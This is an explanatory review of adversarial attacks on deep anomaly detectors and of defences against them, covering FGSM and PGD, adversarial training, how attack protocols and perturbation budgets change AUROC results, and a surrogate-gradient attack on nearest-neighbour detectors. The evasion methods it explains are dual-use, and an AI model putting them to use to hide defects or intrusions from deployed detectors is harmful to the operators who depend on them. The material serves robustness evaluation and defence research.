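# Adversarial defences for deep anomaly detectors: the techniques and how their robustness is compared

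## How deep anomaly detectors work and how they are evaded

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that do not fit the usual pattern in a set of data, such as a scratched part on a production line, a pump running at the wrong pressure, or an intruder's traffic on a company network. A deep anomaly detector does this with a neural network, a layered function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to examples. A known weakness of neural networks is that a very small, well-chosen change to an input can change the output a lot. An attacker can use this to make a detector miss a defect or raise a false alarm. An adversarial defence is a change to the detector or its training meant to make this manipulation harder. Researchers have proposed defences for detectors that work on images, time series (like sensor readings) and network traffic.

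### Scores and thresholds

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Normal data follow a probability density $p^+(x)$, where $x$ is one input written as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and anomalies lie where that density is very low. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs of screws, so a detector instead uses an anomaly score $s(x)$, which should be high where the density is low. The detector raises an alarm only if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold.

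Where to put $\tau$ depends on the consequences of different mistakes. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of alerts a day, so it takes those with the highest scores. A card company that freezes a card at every alarm has a different problem, because each false alarm angers a customer. In both cases, an attacker only needs a fraudulent payment to score just below $\tau$, even if it still looks somewhat unusual.

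### Three kinds of detector

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The encoder $E$ compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average rebuilding error over $n$ normal examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|x_i - D_\theta(E_\theta(x_i))\right\|^2$$

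For a new input, the same error is the anomaly score. The short code has room only for the regularities of the training data, so the autoencoder should reconstruct normal inputs almost exactly and distort anomalies. This does not always happen. When Ruff and colleagues tried an autoencoder on MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 industrial objects and textures, it separated damaged bottles from good ones very well but did worse than guessing on zippers.

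Nearest-neighbour detectors compare an input with a store of normal examples. The best-known one for industrial images is PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021). PatchCore runs each defect-free training image through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and takes the intermediate values at each position. These values form a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes one small patch of the image and its surroundings. PatchCore uses the middle layers because the deepest ones lose local detail and are biased towards ImageNet's categories, which have little to do with industrial defects.

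All these vectors go into a memory bank. It grows quickly: *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which builds on PatchCore, counts 784 vectors per image and some 200,000 for a typical training set of 200 to 300 images. PatchCore therefore keeps a subset. It repeatedly adds the vector that lies farthest from those already chosen, so that every discarded vector still has a close relative in the bank. The score of a test image is then

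$$s(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)}\ \min_{m \in M}\ \|p - m\|_2$$

where $P(x)$ is the set of patch vectors of the image, $M$ is the memory bank, and $\|p-m\|_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. In words: find the nearest stored neighbour of every patch, and report the largest of these distances. Roth and colleagues then scale the result, so that the score rises if the nearest neighbour is itself a rare kind of normal patch. *Memory Bank Correction* replaces the single nearest neighbour with the mean distance to the nine nearest.

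Because the formula takes a maximum, an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing just one patch of a good part away from the bank. To hide a defect, the attacker has to bring every suspicious patch below the threshold at once, which is harder if the defect is large.

*PaAno+* (2026) applies the same scheme to time series. It cuts the series into short windows, turns each into a vector, and scores a window by its average cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) to the $k$ nearest stored prototypes. The score of a single moment is the average over all windows that cover it, so one manipulated window counts for less than one manipulated patch does in PatchCore. *PaAno+* also reports strong robustness to memory size, with detection staying stable when the bank shrank to 1% of its original size, but this result does not measure robustness to attacks.

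Autoencoders and nearest-neighbour detectors are one-class detectors, meaning that they learn only from normal examples. Network intrusion detectors often instead use a classifier trained on past traffic labelled as harmless or as an attack. The classifier's estimated probability of an attack serves as the score.

Two-class classification is a different problem from anomaly detection, even though the output looks the same. Ruff and colleagues point out that if the labelled examples represent both normal and anomalous cases well, the task is, strictly speaking, ordinary classification. But anything outside the normal counts as an anomaly, so a collection of known attacks rarely represents future ones. Most fields lack even that collection. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* that anomalies are far rarer than normal cases and often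 coincide with critical failures or hazardous events, which makes labelled examples costly to obtain. Most current research therefore does without labels.

An engineer who has labelled attacks can disguise them, add the disguised versions to the training data, and teach the classifier to recognise them, but the builder of a one-class detector has no anomalies to disguise. A good result for a defence in an intrusion classifier is therefore weak evidence that the same defence will work in a one-class detector, and vice versa.

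### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained detector, while a poisoning attack corrupts the detector by changing its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two as separate classes. For example, an attacker can poison a memory-bank detector by slipping a picture of a cracked part into the training set. The detector then stores the crack as normal, and pictures of later parts with the same crack will have a close neighbour in the bank without being manipulated. In an evasion attack the bank stays clean, so the attacker has to alter the test picture. The defences covered here are against evasion.

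An evasion attack can either lower the score of an anomaly so that it passes as normal, or raise the score of a normal input to cause a false alarm. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studies the first case on data from the testbed of a cyber-physical system (machinery under computer control), where the anomalies were periods of deliberate physical attack and the adversary tries to make them look like routine operation. False alarms matter when a fraud team can review only a fixed number of alerts, because enough of them at the top of the list push the real fraud off it. Evaluations differ in which inputs they attack, and this affects their results considerably.

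The damage an attacker can do depends on what they know. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, and black-box attackers, who have only limited access. Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, also lists grey-box attackers, who fall in between and may, for instance, know the type of network but not its parameters.

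The line between grey-box and black-box attacks is loose in practice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe a transfer attack, in which the adversary knows roughly how the target network is built and which data it was trained on, but has no access to the network itself. The adversary can train a substitute network and compute the attack on that, hoping it will also work on the target. Mądry and colleagues class this as a black-box attack, though it would count as grey-box by the definition above. It is safer to check what the attacker in an experiment knew than to rely on the label.

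How effective a defence looks can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors that guard medical neural networks against manipulated patient data, and selects more carefully which patients' data they learn from. This raised recall, the share of anomalies that the detector catches, by 16.2% on average against black-box attackers, but by 3.93% against white-box attackers.

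### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that small changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up over many dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input numbers, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker moves every input number by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, a shift of 8/255 per pixel is hard to see, but if the weights average 0.1 in size, the 1,024 shifts raise the score by about 3.2. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect because its contributions to the score cancel on average.

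Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. The result is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model, with parameters $\theta$, is on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each input number increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single input number may change. The size of a change, measured by its largest component, is called the $L_\infty$ distance.

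A one-class detector has no classification loss, so an attacker can target its anomaly score instead. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) attacks autoencoders by increasing the loss $L = y \cdot s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the reconstruction error and $y$ is $+1$ for a normal input and $-1$ for an anomaly. This raises the score of normal inputs and lowers the score of anomalies.

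FGSM takes a single large step in the direction that looked best at the start. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small ones and checks the direction again each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if a step goes outside the allowed range. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. Three upward steps bring the pixel to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection sets it back to 0.53. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value moves back down, which cannot happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

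Mądry and colleagues regard PGD as about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation budget, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. This conjecture is about image classifiers, and an anomaly score computed with a minimum and a maximum, such as PatchCore's, may well behave differently.

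### Adversarial training in one formula

The same work by Mądry and colleagues states what a defender would like to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which chooses the parameters that keep this worst loss low on average, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Adversarial training approximates the formula by alternating between the two parts. It runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, updates the parameters on the altered inputs, then repeats with the updated network.

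If the inner search were perfect and the remaining loss close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. PGD finds changes that raise the loss but cannot rule out worse ones, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee robustness. The loss also did not come close to zero in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best classifier was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% accurate against transferred ones.

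Lo and colleagues note that one-class detectors are trained only on normal inputs, so $y$ is always $+1$ and the inner attack only raises scores. Training therefore exposes the detector to attacks that cause false alarms, but not to attacks that hide anomalies.

### AUROC, and how it falls below one half

Most studies measure detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It can be computed as the share of all anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly scores higher, counting ties as half.

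If two normal inputs score 0.2 and 0.3 and two anomalies score 0.6 and 0.7, the anomaly scores higher in all four anomaly-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 4/4 = 1. A detector that assigned scores at random would score the anomaly higher in half of the pairs on average, for an AUROC of 0.5. Ruff and colleagues stress that this value holds however few anomalies the test set contains. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less so for someone who has to run one at a fixed threshold.

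Now let an attacker shift every score by 0.35 in the harmful direction. The normal inputs rise to 0.55 and 0.65, the anomalies fall to 0.25 and 0.35, and the anomaly loses all four pairs. The AUROC is 0. Random scores could not do this, because they carry no information about which input is which. The attacker does have that information, and uses it to turn the ranking round. (Had only the anomalies moved, they would still win three pairs of four, and the AUROC would be 0.75.)

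The performance of real detectors falls almost that far under attack. Lo and colleagues attacked an undefended autoencoder on five datasets, using 32 by 32 pixel images, and altered both normal and anomalous inputs. For the transfer attack, they computed the changes on another type of detector.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Clean AUROC | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.350 | 0.051 | 0.790 |
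| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.469 | 0.088 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.186 | 0.034 | 0.227 |
| MVTec AD (industrial products) | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.595 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.204 | 0.034 | 0.220 |

PGD does far more harm than FGSM with the same perturbation budget, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate any detector's robustness. The damage also depends on what the attacker knows. On the industrial images, a change of 2/255 per pixel nearly reverses the detector's ranking if the attacker knows the detector, but barely harms it if the attack was built on a substitute model. Such transfer attacks do serious damage on CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech, but the detector was hardly better than chance on those datasets before the attack.

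An AUROC under 0.5 does not prove that a detector was attacked. The autoencoder that Ruff and colleagues tried on zippers scored 0.35 on unaltered photographs. Switching a reversed ranking back does not undo the harm of an attack. On MNIST, it would raise the AUROC under attack from 0.051 to 0.949, but it would also lower the clean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.036, and an attacker who learned of the switch would push the scores the other way.

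## Choosing the attack: which inputs are altered and by how much

The choice of which test inputs to alter and the choice of how far to alter them can each change the measured AUROC by more than a defence does. Lo and colleagues attacked both normal and anomalous images, which nearly reversed an undefended autoencoder's rankings. Other researchers attacked only one of the two groups, which makes a detector look more robust.

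### Three published protocols

According to Lo and colleagues, Goodge and colleagues altered only the anomalous test inputs when they tested their defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE). This suits their data from a cyber-physical testbed, because an attacker who tampers with a pump wants the readings from that period to look normal and gains little by changing readings from other periods.

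By contrast, only normal test images were altered in the evaluation of ARAE, which trains an autoencoder on attacked inputs mainly to improve detection on unattacked ones. The evaluation therefore covers an attacker who wants to cause false alarms, but not one who wants to hide an anomaly.

Lo and colleagues alter every test input. Their loss is $y$ times the reconstruction error, so PGD raises the scores of normal inputs and lowers those of anomalies.

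A small example shows how much the choice of attack matters. Suppose two normal inputs score 0.2 and 0.3, two anomalies score 0.6 and 0.7, and the attacker can shift any score by 0.3.

| Attack | Normal scores | Anomaly scores | Pairs won by the anomaly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Anomalies only | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4 | 3.5 of 4 | 0.875 |
| Normal inputs only | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7 | 3.5 of 4 | 0.875 |
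| Both | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Before the attack, the gaps between anomalies and normal inputs range from 0.3 to 0.5. Shifting one group by 0.3 closes only the smallest gap, creating the tie that accounts for the half point. Shifting both groups by 0.3 changes each gap by 0.6, more than the largest gap, so every pair changes order.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.875 and still miss every anomaly. Suppose that before the attack the operator set the alarm threshold at 0.45, halfway between the two groups. Attacking only the anomalies lowers their scores to 0.3 and 0.4, so the detector misses both. The AUROC stays high because it depends only on whether anomalies score above normal inputs, not on the threshold. When an experiment alters only one group, the share of anomalies missed (or of false alarms) at a fixed threshold is therefore more informative than the AUROC.

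### The same detectors under different attacks

Lo and colleagues compared the protocols by running all of them on the same detectors. For MNIST, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit, treated the other nine digits as anomalies, and averaged the ten results. They did the same with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Anomalies made up half of every test set. The table compares an undefended autoencoder, one with adversarial training, and one with PrincipaLS. PrincipaLS is their own defence, which combines adversarial training with restrictions on the code that the encoder passes to the decoder.

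| Attack (PGD) | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, PrincipaLS | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.577 |
| Anomalies only | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.881 | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Normal inputs only | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.905 | 0.111 | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |

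On MNIST, whether adversarial training appears to help depends on which images the attacker alters. The adversarially trained autoencoder scores 0.578 higher than the undefended one when only normal images are altered, but 0.186 lower when only anomalies are. Even PrincipaLS does worse than no defence in the second case. The same reversal occurs on Fashion-MNIST, where the undefended autoencoder scores 0.788 and the adversarially trained one 0.677 when only anomalies are altered. Lo and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training on normal images alone.

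They also write that the undefended detector does best against an attack on anomalies. This is true on the two datasets of simple greyscale images, but not on CIFAR-10, where PrincipaLS reached 0.407 and the undefended detector 0.332.

The undefended autoencoder is far easier to damage by altering normal images than by altering anomalies. In the example above, the two attacks were equally effective because every score moved by the same amount. A likely reason for the difference is that there are many more ways to spoil a reconstruction than to improve one. An attacker can raise the error on a handwritten 8 by pushing the decoder towards almost any other output, but lowering the error on a 3 requires a small change that makes a network trained on 8s draw a better 3.

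In a test like APAE's, a high AUROC under attack may therefore be weak evidence that the defence works. On MNIST, an undefended autoencoder still has an AUROC of 0.939 under such an attack, so a defended one that scored 0.93 would show no benefit from the defence. The defended score needs to be reported with the undefended baseline under the same attack.

### What the attack tries to maximise

Two evaluations can alter the same images by the same amount and still give different results, because their attacks have different objectives. Lo and colleagues tested two other losses that they trace to ARAE.

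One replaces the reconstruction error with the error relative to the original, unaltered image:

$$L = y\,\|D(E(x^t)) - x\|_2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ attack steps, and $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder. A detector in use compares the reconstruction with the altered image it receives, because it does not have $x$. An attack on this loss therefore optimises a different quantity from the anomaly score. On MNIST, the adversarially trained autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.863 under this attack and 0.357 under an attack on the actual anomaly score.

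The other loss measures how far the attack moves the encoder's output:

$$L = y\,\|E(x^t) - E(x)\|_2$$

This was weaker still, leaving the same autoencoder at 0.914 and even the undefended one at 0.773. The formula suggests why. For an anomaly, $y$ is $-1$, so the objective is to keep the encoder's output unchanged, which the unaltered image already does perfectly. The attack can therefore harm normal images, but its objective does not reward disguising anomalies. Changing the code also need not raise the reconstruction error, because the decoder may rebuild the altered image well from the new code.

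The name "PGD" specifies how an attack searches but not which loss it optimises, so a reader should check that the loss is the score the detector reports, or something that closely follows it.

Even with the right loss, PGD is not always the strongest gradient attack. Lo and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM, which takes repeated steps like PGD but adds up the gradients of earlier steps, so one misleading gradient has less influence. Against the undefended autoencoder, MI-FGSM produced a lower AUROC than PGD on four of the five datasets (0.022 instead of 0.051 on MNIST, for example), but these differences are small compared with those between protocols.

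### Which protocol fits which attacker

In the comparison by Lo and colleagues, the attack on both groups gave the lowest AUROC for every detector and dataset, so they recommend it as the standard test. It suits the worst-case question of whether any allowed manipulation of the inputs can disturb the ranking. A defence that withstands it has no weakness in one group that an attack on only the other would have missed.

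The objection is that few real attackers want both to hide anomalies and to cause false alarms. A fraudster wants one payment to look ordinary and does not care how honest customers' payments score. A network intruder may be unable to alter other people's traffic. In these cases, the realistic attack alters only anomalies, and a defence that lowers the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.753 under that attack would make detection worse, however well it prevents false alarms.

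Reporting the two groups separately as well as together lets an operator pick the figure that matches the threat and shows where a gain comes from. In the MNIST results, adversarial training helped a great deal with false alarms but worsened performance on disguised anomalies. These opposite effects cannot be seen in the single figure of 0.357 for the combined attack.

Results can be similarly uneven across kinds of normal data, which an average can hide. The undefended autoencoder's average AUROC on MNIST was 0.051, but the detector trained on the digit 1 scored 0.463 and those trained on the other nine digits scored 0.026 or less. On MVTec AD, where the average was 0.032, the AUROC was 0.000 for at least ten of the 15 products and materials, including bottles, cables and screws.

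The choice of autoencoder makes less difference. Lo and colleagues attacked seven detectors of this family on MNIST, and their AUROCs fell from between 0.946 and 0.979 to between 0.051 and 0.295. ARAE, with no other defence added, scored 0.133. The best of them was Puzzle-AE, which learns by solving image puzzles and, like ARAE, uses attacked inputs in training.

### How large a change to allow

The perturbation budget should allow changes that a real attacker could make without being noticed, and exclude changes so large that the input becomes something else. Without this limit, an attack can defeat any detector. When Lo and colleagues removed it, the AUROC fell to 0.000 on all five datasets.

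The right size for the change depends on the data. Lo and colleagues allowed the largest change on MNIST (25/255, about 10% of the brightness range) and the smallest on MVTec AD (2/255, less than 1%). This may be because a digit stays legible under changes that would hide a faint scratch on metal.

The undefended autoencoder's AUROC under PGD was nearly the same on these two datasets, 0.051 and 0.032, but the attacker's budget was twelve times larger on MNIST, so the similar figures are not evidence of equal vulnerability.

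A larger budget made the attack much stronger in these experiments, while extra PGD steps made little difference. Results should still include the step count, because an attack with too few steps makes the detector look more robust than it is. But an unstated or unusually small budget distorts a comparison more.

The same $\varepsilon$ may also give the attacker more power on a larger image, because small changes add up over the inputs, as the weighted-sum example showed. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2026) attack MVTec AD with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, four times that of Lo and colleagues. Their images are also larger, at 448 by 448 pixels instead of 32 by 32. With three colour values per pixel, the attacker can change about 602,000 numbers instead of 3,072.

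Comparing budgets is harder still when the distances differ. Khan and Krawczyk tested a defended detector on MVTec AD with two kinds of limit. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the AUROC was 76.2%. Under an $L_2$ budget, which limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, it was 93.6%. The $L_2$ budget was 64/255, which looks eight times larger but is much smaller. If every one of the 602,000 values changes by 8/255, the straight-line distance is

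$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{602{,}112} \approx 24.3$$

while the $L_2$ budget allows only $64/255 \approx 0.25$. The $L_\infty$ attacker could move the image about 97 times as far. The high figure of 93.6% therefore mostly reflects a weak attack, and Khan and Krawczyk themselves caution against reading it as special robustness to $L_2$ changes.

Some attackers face limits that neither distance describes well. Lo and colleagues tested an attack that changes only a frame one pixel wide around the image, like a printed border placed around an object. The frame covers 124 of the 1,024 pixels, and on MNIST the attack could change each of them by up to 160/255, which an $L_\infty$ limit of 25/255 would have ruled out. The AUROC fell to 0.014, lower than under PGD, although the digit itself was untouched.

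Another of their attacks multiplies or divides each pixel by a limited factor, at most 1.25 on MNIST. It did less damage than PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with AUROCs of 0.170 and 0.148, probably because many pixels in those images are black and scaling a value of zero leaves it at zero. It did more damage than PGD on the video frames of ShanghaiTech.

Pixel budgets do not carry over directly to other kinds of data. In a time series, a small delay can change many readings at once without looking odd, which is a reason to use a distance measure that allows for stretching in time. After a change to network traffic, the packets must still work. For both kinds of data, the budget should be based on what the attacker can physically or technically do.

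Testing at a single budget also leaves robustness just beyond it unmeasured, so Khan and Krawczyk varied the budget for their defended detector. On MVTec AD, its AUROC fell from 97.9% without an attack to 67.0% at 16/255, twice the main budget. On VisA, another set of photographs of industrial products, it fell from 88.5% to 54.3%. Results at several budgets are much easier to compare with other studies than a single figure. In Khan and Krawczyk's comparison with published defences, for instance, COBRA had an AUROC of 75.1% on MVTec AD at a budget of 2/255, and PatchGuard had 68.3% at 8/255. Because the budgets differ, these two figures cannot show which defence is more robust.

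### Attacking a nearest-neighbour detector

PGD needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. An autoencoder provides one because a network computes the reconstruction error from start to finish. A nearest-neighbour detector like PatchCore is more awkward to attack because its score depends on which vector in the memory bank is closest, and the closest vector can change with every step of the attack.

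In a simplified example, each patch has a single feature, and the bank holds normal patches with the values 0 and 1. A test patch with the value 0.4 has a score of 0.4, its distance to 0. An attacker who wants a false alarm follows the gradient and increases the feature by 0.2. The patch is now at 0.6, where its nearest neighbour is 1 and the score is still 0.4. The gradient now points towards lower values, so the next step returns the patch to 0.4. The attack keeps alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 and never reaches 1.8, where the score would be 0.8.

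A real bank holds thousands of vectors with hundreds of features each. Khan and Krawczyk argue that small alterations change the nearest neighbour so readily that the gradient is too noisy to guide standard attacks. So a detector of this kind can look robust only because the attack failed to find the alterations that would cause errors.

The detector they study uses DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images, without retraining it for the inspection task. DINOv2 divides the photograph into 1,024 patches and turns each into a vector of 384 numbers. The memory bank comes from only one to eight photographs of good parts, which is why this is called few-shot detection. A patch's score is its cosine distance to the nearest stored vector, and the image's score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores. This average makes the attack harder still, because only about ten patches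 at a time contribute to its gradient.

Khan and Krawczyk get round the problem with a surrogate, a small network called the DistanceProbe that imitates the nearest-neighbour search. They build and use it as follows:

1. They take 50 photographs of good parts that are not in the memory bank and let DINOv2 compute the patch vectors.
2. For each vector $p$, they find the true distance $d(p)$ to its nearest neighbour in the bank.
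3. They train the probe $g$, a network with three layers, to predict $\log(1+d(p))$ from $p$. The logarithm keeps a few very large distances from dominating the training.
4. They freeze the probe and run PGD through the probe and DINOv2 together, back to the pixels.

The probe's output does not switch from one stored vector to another, so its gradient does not jump for that reason. The attack then maximises

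$$\hat L(x) = \frac{1}{|I_0|}\sum_{j \in I_0} g(p_j) - \frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{j \in I_1} g(p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the vector of patch $j$, $I_0$ is the set of patches that show normal material, and $I_1$ is the set that show a defect. In words: raise the average predicted distance in normal areas and lower it in defective ones. A photograph of a good part has no defective patches, so only the first term applies.

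A PGD attack with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced the detector's AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.5% to 25.8% when it had four reference photographs per product. The AUROC fell from 91.2% to 24.9% on VisA, and from 78.7% to 32.1% on MPDD, a set of photographs of metal parts. A larger memory bank gave no clear protection. On MVTec AD, the AUROC under attack was 20.8% with one reference photograph and 23.5% with eight. The attack also made the detector worse at locating defects. With four photographs, its score for how well its map of suspicious areas covers the real defects fell from 92.4% to 11.3%.

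These falls show that the detector is vulnerable even though its own score gives poor gradients. They do not show that it is more robust than the autoencoder that fell to 0.032 on the same dataset, because the image sizes, budgets and attacks differ. The loss above may also do less damage than it could, because it raises the scores of the normal areas in a photograph of a defective part. This spoils the map of defects but can keep the score of the whole image high, when someone hiding the part would want it low. An attack that lowers the score of every patch in such a photograph might reduce the AUROC further.

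The attacker in this experiment has access to the DINOv2 network, the memory bank, the location of each defect, and 50 additional photographs of good parts. Khan and Krawczyk consider this consistent with a white-box attacker. Unlike the substitute in a transfer attack, the probe replaces only the last stage of the detector, and the gradient still passes through the real vision network.

How well the attack works depends on how well the probe imitates the search. Khan and Krawczyk tested the probe on patches it had not seen in training, and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85 for every product (1 would mean that both put the patches in the same order). But the probe was trained only on good parts, and Khan and Krawczyk describe it as faithful near unaltered patches. An attack moves patches away from that region, so the predictions may become less accurate.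 A surrogate attack may fail because the surrogate is poor, so failure alone is not evidence that the detector is robust.

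## Adversarial training when real anomalies are missing

Adversarial training prepares an image classifier for attacks on every class because the training set contains every class. A one-class detector trains only on normal images, so its training includes no anomalies that have been adversarially altered to lower their anomaly scores.

Such training can even make anomalies easier to disguise. The autoencoder has to rebuild altered normal images with little error, and a network that can rebuild a wider range of inputs may also rebuild an altered anomaly well. This would explain why adversarial training made the MNIST autoencoder worse when the attacker altered only anomalies. Most proposed remedies supply artificial anomalies for the training attack to alter. Another uses features from a network already adversarially trained on other images.

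### Plain adversarial training

Lo and colleagues also tested three additions to adversarial training developed by others for classifiers. Feature denoising averages each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image, which smooths out isolated disturbances. Smooth activations replace ReLU, a standard neural network component whose graph has a kink at zero, with a curve that has no kink. Rotation prediction also trains the network to recognise the angle of a rotated image. The table gives the AUROC when PGD alters both normal and anomalous test images.

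| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training | With feature denoising | With smooth activations | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| MVTec AD | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.110 | 0.163 |

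All of these values are below 0.5, so in most pairs the normal image still scores higher than the anomaly. On MVTec AD, where adversarial training raised the AUROC by only 0.021, the anomaly scores higher in about one pair in twenty. On unaltered images, adversarial training changed the AUROC by at most 0.012 on any dataset.

The additions hardly helped. Feature denoising raised the AUROC by at most 0.021 and cut the number of images the detector could process per second by 62%. Smooth activations made the result worse on all five datasets, and rotation prediction helped only on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.007.

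The type of autoencoder mattered more. When Lo and colleagues gave seven detectors the same adversarial training, their AUROCs on MNIST ranged from 0.312 to 0.582. The three best push the codes of normal images towards a distribution chosen in advance, which suggests restricting the code helps. On CIFAR-10, however, no detector exceeded 0.195.

Newer detectors for industrial images have the same problem. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to six of them and attacked the results with 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The training raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD under attack from 3.9% to 14.3%, but lowered its clean AUROC from 99.1% to 92.3%. GLASS was the most robust of the six, with 26.7% under attack and 84.2% on clean images. GLASS already trains on artificial anomalies, so having them in training is not enough to make a detector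 robust.

### Attacking the code during training

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, kept to normal images but changed the target of the training attack. Their attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the encoder's output furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2^2$$

They then train the autoencoder on the altered image by minimising

$$\|x-D(E(x+\delta))\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2^2$$

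The first term makes the decoder rebuild the original image from the altered one. The second, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1, keeps the two codes close. Salehi and colleagues expect this to confine all codes to a compact region, so that the decoder produces something normal even when the input is an anomaly. In their example, an ordinary autoencoder trained on 8s reproduces a 1 perfectly, whereas ARAE outputs an 8, which gives the 1 a high reconstruction error.

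ARAE was intended mainly to improve detection when inputs are not attacked. Its average AUROC on clean MNIST images was 0.975, compared with 0.959 for the same network trained on images with random noise.

The robustness test was much narrower, covering only detectors trained on the digit 8, and it altered only normal images. ARAE's AUROC was 0.86 at a budget of 0.05 and 0.76 at 0.1, while that of LSA, another autoencoder-based detector, fell to 0.56 and 0.17. LSA differs from ARAE in more than its training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

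A budget of 0.1 is almost the same as the 25/255 that Lo and colleagues used. When they attacked both groups, ARAE's AUROC averaged 0.133 over all ten digits, and adding adversarial training against the anomaly score raised it to 0.341.

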